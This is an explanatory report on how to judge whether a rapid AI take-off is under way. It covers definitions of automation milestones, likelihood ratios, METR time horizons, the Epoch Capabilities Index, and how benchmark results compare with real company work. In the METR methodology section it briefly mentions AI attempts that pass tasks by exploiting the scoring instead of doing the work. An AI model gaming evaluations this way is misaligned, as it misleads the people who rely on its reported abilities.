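# How to judge whether a rapid AI take-off is under way

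## What a rapid take-off is and what makes a sign of it informative

A rapid AI take-off is a period in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI), and later the economy, speeds up sharply because AI systems do the work of improving AI and producing goods and services. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the leading AI companies openly aim to automate their own research and development, and that OpenAI's chief executive expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. If such plans succeed and progress speeds up sharply, governments may have months to deal with changes they had expected to spread over decades. If the plans fall short, or the economy absorbs better AI slowly, emergency measures could be expensive mistakes.

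In this report, an indicator is an observable quantity or event that should differ depending on whether a take-off is under way. Candidates include scores on AI tests, productivity statistics, interest rates and the testimony of company staff. In late 2026, measures of what AI can do point to acceleration, most national statistics do not, and people can read market prices either way. The indicators conflict partly because definitions are loose and partly because they measure different stages of the same process.

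### Transformative AI, take-off and intelligence explosion

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a definition along these lines in 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, includes it among eight definitions of advanced AI. The definition depends on the AI's effects, so a system that could do any job but sat unused on a company's servers would not meet it. Forecasters often quantify these effects as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. World output would then grow by about 30% a year instead of roughly 3%, and the economy would double in under three years.

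Economists sometimes put more weight on capability when they define transformative AI. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) examines what happens as AI systems approach mastery of all the cognitive work humans can do. Korinek compares this change with the Industrial Revolution in terms of which input is scarce. Before industrialisation, land was the bottleneck. Afterwards firms could accumulate machines, human labour became the scarce input, and living standards in advanced economies rose about twentyfold. AI that reproduces human intelligence would remove the labour bottleneck. In scenarios that Korinek built with Donghyun Suh, output grows by about a fifth over twenty years under business as usual and more than tenfold if transformative AI arrives, while the total return to labour first rises and then falls to near zero. An economist using this definition could say that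 transformative AI had arrived before any growth figures changed, which Karnofsky's definition would not allow.

A take-off is the period in which AI progress or its effects go from roughly the historical pace to a far faster one. An intelligence explosion is a take-off driven by AI improving AI, in which each round of improvement speeds up the next. The idea dates from the 1960s, when a computing pioneer predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a modern version, in which a company with an AI as good as its best researchers runs thousands or millions of copies of it. Today, perhaps a few dozen people produce the biggest advances. A take-off could also happen without an intelligence explosion, for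 example if cheap robots and many more chips lifted economic growth while AI research continued at its old pace.

### Research, capability and output can speed up separately

People who say that "AI is accelerating" may mean that AI research, AI capability or economic output is speeding up, and none of these guarantees the next. Research speeds up when a company gets through more ideas and experiments per month. Capability speeds up when the resulting systems improve by more per month. Output speeds up when the economy's growth rate rises.

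If AI assistants let a laboratory prepare twice as many experiments, its models may still improve no faster than before, because it has no spare chips to run the experiments on or because the remaining ideas are harder to find. More capable models may also fail to raise economic output much. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) models an economy in which cognitive work and physical capital complement each other. In that model, with capital and technology held fixed, an infinite supply of cognitive labour raises gross domestic product (GDP) only about fourfold, because thinking cannot replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. Regulation could also hold output back for decades after a rapid rise in capability. Output could instead rise more abruptly than capability, if rules keep AI out of the economy until it is powerful enough to overwhelm them and its effects then arrive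 all at once.

Davidson therefore measures two speeds. For capability, the main measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned doing it in 2020, and "readily" means firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson concedes that nobody can currently measure most such quantities directly. For output, the measure is the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%.

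Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a test that avoids arbitrary growth rates. In his test, a take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The test depends on the ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. By that standard, nothing since 1913 looks like even a moderately fast take-off, because every doubling of world output since then has taken more than half as long as the one before it.

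### The date of automation and the speed of what follows

Many forecasts are about when AI will automate AI research, which is a separate question from how fast AI will improve afterwards. The forecast dates also depend on how the question is worded.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster on the staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave an unusually exact definition in January 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Take whichever AI company is in the lead and imagine that it fires its entire technical staff. AI research counts as fully automated if the company's progress on relevant benchmarks (standardised tests of AI) then slows by less than 25%. Cotra calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary", and gave the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. A later post on Planned Obsolescence set other milestones around it. Write *v*(H+A) for the pace of progress with humans and AI working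 together, *v*(A) for AI alone and *v*(H) for humans alone. The milestones then become:

| Milestone | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *v*(A) > 0 | AI makes some progress unaided |
| Parity | *v*(A) > *v*(H) | Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the humans |
| Full automation, 25% threshold | *v*(A) > 0.75 × *v*(H+A) | Losing the humans costs less than a quarter of the pace |
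| Supremacy | *v*(A) > *v*(H+A) | Losing the humans raises the pace |

A company where AI alone would work at 60% of the joint pace, and humans alone at 30%, has passed parity. It has not reached full automation, because firing the staff would slow it by 40% and Cotra sets the limit at 25%. If she had set the limit at 50%, the same company would count as fully automated.

Cotra warns that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, the choice of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Two people who share those guesses would forecast two years and five years if one meant adequacy and the other meant supremacy.

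A 2023 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues contains a more extreme case. AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Most readers would take these two milestones to mean nearly the same thing. Full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which accounts for some of the gap, but the survey also showed that wording alone can shift answers by a decade or more.

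The most discussed forecast of late 2026 needs the same care. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather keep than the best human research team in the world working without AI. This is a demanding form of Cotra's parity because it compares AI alone with humans alone. A company that reached it could still lose far more than a quarter of its pace by dismissing its staff. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that a further milestone, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

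None of these dates settles how fast progress would be afterwards. Cotra thinks parity would massively accelerate progress, because AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Someone who thinks chips or ideas are the main constraint could accept Cotra's date for parity but reject the one-year gap Cotra allows between parity and supremacy. (A later section covers whether faster research would lead to still faster research.) Davidson also observes that, for any fixed cost of training human-level AI, a faster take-off implies a later arrival, because the weaker systems along the way would have helped little. Evidence that today's AI already helps researchers a great deal is therefore a reason to expect automation sooner, and also some reason to expect a longer ramp up to it.

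### From research effort to published statistics

A change inside an AI laboratory reaches government statistics through a chain of causes. A company puts researchers and computing power into research. The research leads to better training methods and then to a more capable model, which at first only the company can use. The company then builds products on the model and sells them. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* divides what comes next into early adoption and adaptation. In its example, programming, users first tried "vibe coding", leaving most of the work to the AI, and only later worked out more disciplined methods for serious software. As firms reorganise, their output changes, and statistical agencies measure the change and publish it some time later.

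| Link in the chain | What an observer can look at | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | How researchers spend their time; how a company divides its computing power; the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews | First |
| Capability inside the company | Scores of unreleased models | Soon after research speeds up |
| Capability in public | Benchmark scores and time horizons of released models | When the company chooses to release |
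| Use | Number of users, AI company revenue, changes in hiring | Months to years later |
| Output | Production, productivity, employment | Years later, possibly decades |
| Published statistics | Official estimates and their revisions | After the output they measure |
| Expectations (beside the chain) | Interest rates, share prices, surveys, forecasts | Whenever people change their minds |

A leading indicator moves before the change an observer wants to detect, and a lagging indicator moves after it. The same measure can be either, depending on the change. Benchmark scores lead GDP by a long way, but they lag a speed-up in AI research, because the research has to succeed before scores can rise. Expectations can't be reliably classed as either, because a bond trader may anticipate a take-off years before it happens or anticipate one that never does.

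The later links are slow, but it is hard to say how slow. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the adoption of electric power by two to four decades. They add that software needs no new wiring, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But fast sign-ups do not show that firms have reorganised their work, which was the slow part with electricity.

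Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues against waiting for growth figures, because growth is an effect of AI capability and may arrive after the events that matter most. The essay's precedent is European colonial expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but the growth of world output picked up markedly only around 1850. Kokotajlo admits that one precedent is limited evidence. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano was unpersuaded, and expected AI products to have such short development cycles that companies could deploy each generation, and lift growth, before a much better one existed. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the same essay, noted that steam engines, dynamos and computers required costly restructuring, so such a technology may at first lower output and productivity. If so, a few years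 of flat productivity figures are compatible with both the early part of a take-off and no take-off at all.

### How far one observation should move an opinion

The most basic requirement for an indicator is that it should take different values with and without a take-off. The likelihood ratio makes this exact. It is the probability of an observation if a take-off is under way, divided by the probability of the same observation if one is not:

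likelihood ratio = P(observation | take-off) ÷ P(observation | no take-off)

A person can update an opinion by converting the probability of a take-off into odds and multiplying the odds by the ratio. Suppose a new AI model sets a record score on a well-known benchmark. The chance of such a record might be, say, 95% in a take-off and 90% without one, because ordinary progress also produces records often. The ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. A person who began with a 20% probability of a take-off had odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. After the record, the odds are 0.264 and the probability is 20.9%, which is too small a change to matter.

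By contrast, an observation with a 40% chance in a take-off and a 10% chance otherwise has a ratio of 4, and would raise the same person's probability from 20% to 50%. It is stronger evidence than a new record, even though it is less likely than a record in a take-off. Vivid or widely predicted events can therefore be poor evidence, and obscure ones good evidence. The absence of an expected event is also evidence, and a stall in benchmark scores can be much more informative than a rise. If no record appeared when one was due, the ratio would be 5% ÷ 10%, and the person's odds would halve.

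A result can be surprising without having a high ratio. Lifland and colleagues report that in August 2026 even their most aggressive model gave a probability below 4% to AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. They then calculated that a report by METR on the AI company Anthropic implied a speed-up of that size. This is strong evidence that their model was wrong, but how strongly it supports a take-off depends on the denominator, which is the chance that METR would have published similar figures with no take-off under way. That could happen because of a burst of progress from other sources or a flaw in the measure. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but described that share as a guess. Because the speed-up is only an estimate, its ratio is lower than if it were known for certain. A later section covers the problems of combining the ratios of several indicators.

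### Level, rate and acceleration

Many mistakes about take-off come from confusing how high a measure is, how fast it is rising, and whether the rise is getting faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI fits to results on dozens of benchmarks, shows the difference. In January 2026 its highest level was 154, and Cotra reported on Planned Obsolescence that it had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 169. On that forecast, the index would keep reaching new highs, but at roughly the same rate as before, so its acceleration would be about zero.

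An observer needs at least three readings to detect acceleration. An index that stands at 100, 115 and 130 in successive years is rising at a constant rate, but if the third reading is 144, the rate has increased from 15 points a year to 29. METR's report on Anthropic estimated a similar change in the company's own capabilities index, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR estimated that the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

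Acceleration is harder to establish than a rate because errors add up and the result depends on the choice of scale. If each reading carries an independent error of the same typical size, the error in the acceleration is about 1.7 times the error in a single year's rate. A quantity that doubles every six months gains more in each half-year than in the last, but its percentage growth is constant. For judging a take-off, only a shrinking doubling time would count as acceleration. Index points have no natural unit. When METR recalculated with other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the later rate of progress ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, or from hardly any change to nearly triple the pace.

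Even if a jump from 15 points a year to 29 is well established, it could be a one-time increase. In an intelligence explosion the rate would keep rising, which only later measurements can confirm. A high rate may have serious consequences even if it stops rising. Lifland and colleagues extend the recent rate in a straight line, assuming no additional help from automation, and still project a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.

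Casual observers are badly placed to notice any of this. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares them to a bystander watching a car go past, to whom 200 miles an hour looks much like 300, though 300 is close to a record for such vehicles. AI already improves faster than most people can follow, so the public could miss a dramatic acceleration, at least early on. The general impression that AI is moving very fast is about equally likely whether or not a rapid take-off is under way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

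### Lead time, gaming, access and thresholds

A sign can have an enormous likelihood ratio and still come too late. If world output doubled within a single year, hardly anyone would doubt that a take-off was under way, but it would be too late for almost any preparation. Early signs are less conclusive, because a rise in automated research, for example, leads to a rise in output only if every later step also succeeds. The choice of indicator therefore depends on the decision it informs. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety and security measures should respond to capability, since dangerous abilities can matter before they are widely deployed, while labour policy can wait for effects in the labour market. Benchmarks are an imperfect early warning even of those effects. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that trying to anticipate job automation with ever more elaborate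 benchmarks is fundamentally flawed, even when the benchmarks are expensive ones that experts built from realistic tasks.

An indicator also loses value when people can raise it without changing what it is supposed to measure. Chan and colleagues, who propose fourteen metrics of automation in AI research, list the ways this happens to capability tests. Questions leak into training data, scores shift with the software that surrounds the model, and companies may leave out weak results. Saturation also makes a test less informative, even if nobody inflates the scores. Once every good model scores close to 100%, it will do so with or without a take-off, and the ratio falls to 1. Some statistics from inside companies are also easy to inflate, such as the percentage of code written by AI, which chief executives like to announce. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises an interview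 in which Cotra prefers a different figure, the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. That share is better evidence of whether humans have stopped taking part in the work, though a company could raise it too, by reviewing carelessly.

The earliest indicators are hard for outsiders to observe. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that outside knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Companies also decide when to publish benchmark scores, usually when they launch a product. Cotra suggests that a leading company could release models only slightly better than its rivals' and keep its best ones secret. Public scores would then look much the same whether or not a take-off had begun inside the company, so the absence of a jump in them would offer very little reassurance.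 Cotra proposes that companies report their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Even a special investigation may require outsiders to take its findings on trust. METR concluded that changes in the growth of computing power could not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but 凤凰网 notes that the public version of the report omits the specific evidence.

Finally, an observer should fix the threshold before the data arrive. Otherwise enthusiasts can set it low enough for any rise to count as a take-off, and sceptics can keep raising it. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for revising plans, such as AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. The second trigger is ambiguous, because 50% of tasks, of working hours and of spending are three different thresholds, and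 a company could pass one of them years before another. It can also be unclear what value of an indicator corresponds to the event of interest. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an automated coder as AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They had long tied that milestone to a time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, but came to doubt whether any finite length corresponds to it. Cotra's 25% rule is more precise than most, since it specifies the company, the comparison and the number. But no company will fire its researchers to test it, so anyone who uses the rule has to estimate the answer from other evidence.

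## Benchmark scores and the length of tasks AI can complete

Most judgements about a take-off start from benchmarks, where a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. These percentages are good for comparing two models released in the same month, but much worse for tracking progress over several years. Two research groups have built longer-lasting measures for that purpose: METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

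### Why single benchmarks wear out

A percentage score cannot go below zero or above 100, so it tends to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top, even when the underlying ability grows steadily. Suppose a model's odds of answering a typical question correctly grow by a factor of about 2.7 every year. Its score might then go from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gain starts at 7 points, climbs to 23 and falls back to 7. Someone who saw only the first four scores would wrongly report an acceleration, and someone who saw only the last four would wrongly report a slowdown.

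Models also pass through the informative middle range of a benchmark's scores faster than they used to. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, by a METR researcher, gives the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was extremely hard for AI systems in early 2024, but they had saturated it about a year later. A saturated test can no longer show what a model is unable to do, which is often what a safety evaluator wants to know. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* explains that nobody can predict the benchmark scores of models in 2035, because nobody has yet written a test hard enough for them.

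Companies can also train for the tests. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) discusses "benchmaxxing", in which a developer pursues high scores while its models lag in the abilities the tests are meant to measure. A developer could get a similar result without meaning to mislead, by buying training data for the subjects that well-known benchmarks cover and neglecting the rest. But these practices don't explain all of the gains. Models have also improved on a set of Epoch AI puzzles based on an undisclosed game, which companies are unlikely to have trained on. On another Epoch AI test, in which models write large software packages from scratch, they do nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in popular ones.

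### How METR turns human working time into a score

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI ability by time horizon, the time that people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The resulting chart became famous. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

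*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR first measures the length of each task by timing people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. If METR has no reliable timings for a task, it uses experts' estimates. The suite it used through most of 2026 had about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

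Next, METR connects the AI to software that gives it tools and manages its steps. The AI attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for attempts that passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR assumes that it does so in a particular way:

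odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*β*

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and *β* are two numbers that METR chooses for each model so that the curve fits its passes and failures as well as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1, which means a 50% chance of success, so *h* is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4, and the formula then gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

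The number *β* measures how sharply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours, its 80% horizon is two and a half hours when *β* is 1, but only about one hour when *β* is 0.6.

A ten-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it works unattended. AI systems are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a ten-hour horizon does not have an even chance at each ten-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each problem, so an employee who knew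 the project might do the same work much faster.

### The level is uncertain, the growth rate less so

In early 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that such estimates depend most on the choice of tasks, which often leaves them uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. When METR dropped the tasks that anyone could find online, the model's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

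The human timings are rough as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for these errors might lower the longest horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The shape of the curve also affects the estimates. METR altered the records so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered records showed a more capable model, but its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9 because the curve no longer flattened to fit failures on easy tasks. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

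Most of these errors have little effect on the estimated growth rate. If every human timing were double its true value, every model's horizon would be doubled too, and the number of months between doublings would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the calculation with several treatments of the human data, and the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR had given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the long tasks would look too short, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

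Doublings of the time horizon would not be equal steps in ability even if the task timings were perfect. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress would therefore seem to speed up as models crossed that range, even if their ability grew steadily. But the leading horizon had reached about an hour by March 2025, so this effect cannot explain the rapid growth since then.

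The doubling time did shrink once. METR's original estimate was seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. After METR revised its tasks for 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that growth had reached about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. The post connected the faster pace with reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding success at tasks. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up so much of companies' computing budgets that they could no longer expand it as quickly. If that explanation is right, the acceleration was real, but it came from a new training method and would have happened without AI doing any of the research.

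### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests

The ECI takes the scores of ordinary benchmarks and works out a common scale for them. Ho and colleagues set out the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has an ability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

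score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer searches for the combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces all the known scores, so nobody has to decide beforehand which tests are hard.

Suppose *α* is 1 throughout, and an older model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. By the formula, its ability is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's. A newer model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its ability is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty and two units above the older model's ability. The formula predicts that it would score about 95% on the easy benchmark. The older model's results link the two benchmarks. With enough such links, the index can compare models that never took the same test and span many years of progress, even though no single benchmark lasts that long.

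The method is least reliable when scores are near 0% or 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, as does a rise from 50% to 67%, so a few questions with faulty answer keys can distort the estimate for a strong model. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding ten to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore has to set it by convention.

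A single index is possible because benchmark scores rise and fall together, even in subjects that seem unrelated. Epoch AI offers two explanations. Models may have an underlying general ability, comparable to IQ in people. Or companies may work to improve each new release in many subjects at once. In the second case, a rising index would be a poor guide to work that companies had neglected.

If the line of ECI scores gets steeper, models are improving faster across the whole collection of tests, which the saturation of one benchmark can't easily explain. Epoch AI therefore considers the index very useful for detecting acceleration. But the slope doesn't show the cause. A steeper line could come from AI doing research, more computing power, a better training method, or developers aiming harder at the kinds of question the benchmarks contain. The same caution applies to Anthropic's internal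 index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a 1.9-fold steepening in that index.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. Each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of additional heat, but no measure of AI has steps of equal size in this sense. The ECI's points are equal only if the formula above is right. Stretching or compressing the upper part of the scale could turn a straight line into an acceleration or a slowdown.

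Lewis's objection applies less to a sudden break than to a gradual upward curve. Smoothly stretching the scale multiplies the rates just before and just after a break by nearly the same factor, so the ratio between them barely changes. A gradual curve can disappear under a different scale. In practice, observers have only a few model releases on each side of any break, so they have to compare periods of many months, over which the stretching may change the ratio more.

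### METR's update of November 2026

By the spring of 2026, METR's suite had too few tasks that were hard for the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra counted 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. By February, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures on long tasks, METR could not tell at what task length the model's success rate would fall to 50%, and in May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

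On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. That is about three and a half eight-hour days, though some press reports called it a working week.

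The new rate matches the tenfold yearly growth calculated from the previous suite. By this measure, AI has kept improving at the fast pace that began around 2024, with little sign of further acceleration during 2026. The predicted slowdown has not appeared either. The two suites contain different tasks, so a modest change in pace could have gone unnoticed. If the trend continued for another year, the task length would grow from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

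The update's title ends with "and are getting harder to measure", and there are several reasons for this. Timing people on long tasks takes many hours. Having three people attempt each of a hundred 27-hour tasks would take 8,100 hours, about four years of one person's work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR had to rely mostly on estimates of human time in the new suite. Models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. When a model does better work than those people, their time is a doubtful guide to the difficulty of what the model achieved.

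The most important difficulty concerns work that a computer cannot score. Reinforcement learning has helped most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to test judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

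The models are improving at this kind of work too. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". But METR has only a few such tasks, and a change from one verbal grade to another can't be converted into a doubling time. Research depends heavily on judgement, so whether a take-off driven by AI research begins could depend on abilities that the time horizon hardly measures.

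### Extrapolated horizons and real work at OpenAI and Google

The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks the famous AI charts are badly misleading about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he used ECI scores to predict the time horizons of OpenAI's and Google's models, then compared the predictions with data on how AI performs on real tasks inside the two companies. At 80% success, the predicted horizon was 33 times the observed one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. According to Faisal, the observed horizons were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes, after an adjustment, at OpenAI, so the predictions would be roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI. The original "AI 2027" scenario overshot by more, with ratios of 111 and 114.

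The companies' own reporting supports the direction of this finding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers how its researchers use AI, how they spend their time, and the code and experiments that result. OpenAI acknowledged in it that its models do worse on the work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) lists some of the figures. AI agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

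That last figure allows a rough check at the 50% level. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's work is probably between two and three hours. METR's highest figure is 27 hours, about ten times as long. That gap is large but well below 33-fold.

Part of Naam's gap comes from the prediction itself. Before METR's old suite saturated, the logarithm of the time horizon followed the ECI closely, so Naam could convert one into the other. Beyond that range the conversion is an extrapolation, and errors in it grow quickly. At the growth rates of early 2026, about 15.5 ECI points and a little over three doublings of the horizon a year, an error of five points would change the predicted horizon by a factor of two. For the most advanced models of 1 September, Naam's method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. METR later measured almost the same number,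 but at 50% success. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the newest models are similar, their 80% horizon on METR's new tasks is closer to three hours, and the prediction was about nine times too high even for the tests, apart from any difference between the tests and office work.

The quantities also cover different kinds of tasks. METR picks tasks that are self-contained, clearly described and possible to complete. Employees hand over whatever they need done, and some of it may be vague or impossible. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections that critics raised, and they can have a large effect at the 80% level. Suppose nobody could do 15% of the assigned tasks. To succeed at 80% overall, an AI would need to succeed at 94% of the rest. With *β* at 0.6 in METR's formula, the impossible tasks would shorten the 80% horizon about tenfold and the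 50% horizon by less than half. If a fifth or more of the tasks were impossible, the AI could not reach 80% at any length.

Differences in scoring and timing can widen the gap. A METR study from March 2026, summarised in METR's *Notes*, found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. A company that counts only work its employees would accept will therefore record a lower success rate than METR would for the same output. If it measures task length by how long its own staff would take, it will also rate the tasks as shorter than METR would, because METR uses newcomers' times.

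These differences explain how one company can describe its AI's abilities in both days and minutes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from September with the same main title, announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is consistent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on everything employees assign. But Naam's figure matters more for judging whether AI can run a research project alone, because most research does not arrive as a series of well-defined tasks.

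Whether the gap is growing matters more for detecting a take-off than how large it is. Epoch AI noted in February that METR itself had found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures on tasks that require operating a computer by sight. Those horizons were growing at about the same rate as the main ones, and a constant gap of that kind only delays when AI reaches a given ability. Naam claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, which would be more worrying for anyone who relies on the charts.

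Faisal reports that the gap with "AI 2027" roughly tripled in that time. Since OpenAI's horizon was also growing, the scenario's horizon must have doubled about every two and a half months or faster. METR measured a doubling every 3.6 months, so the gap widened partly because the scenario's horizon grew faster than the actual trend. The tasks may also have become harder. OpenAI wrote in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work, and if employees assign harder jobs as the AI improves, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. Only testing each new model on the same sample of real tasks could separate these explanations.

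### Discoveries and whole jobs

Another way around the limits of tests is to look at new discoveries, such as a software flaw that nobody had noticed or a proof that nobody had found. These have no answer key and are hard to put into training data in advance. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate at which people make them. The study came before the AI proofs of famous open problems that autumn, so the mathematical record in particular has changed since.

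Counts of discoveries can be misleading. In a field with few discoveries, chance alone produces large swings. An increase from ten notable results one year to fifteen the next is about the size of the ordinary random variation between two such years. An increase from 1,000 to 1,500 is about ten times the variation expected for counts that large. But the largest counts tend to be of minor discoveries, which can multiply because more people are searching. A sharp rise in the number of software flaws found might mean that AI is better at finding them, or that companies are spending more to look. At most, faster discovery in mathematics or security shows that AI is useful in those fields, not that AI development has sped up.

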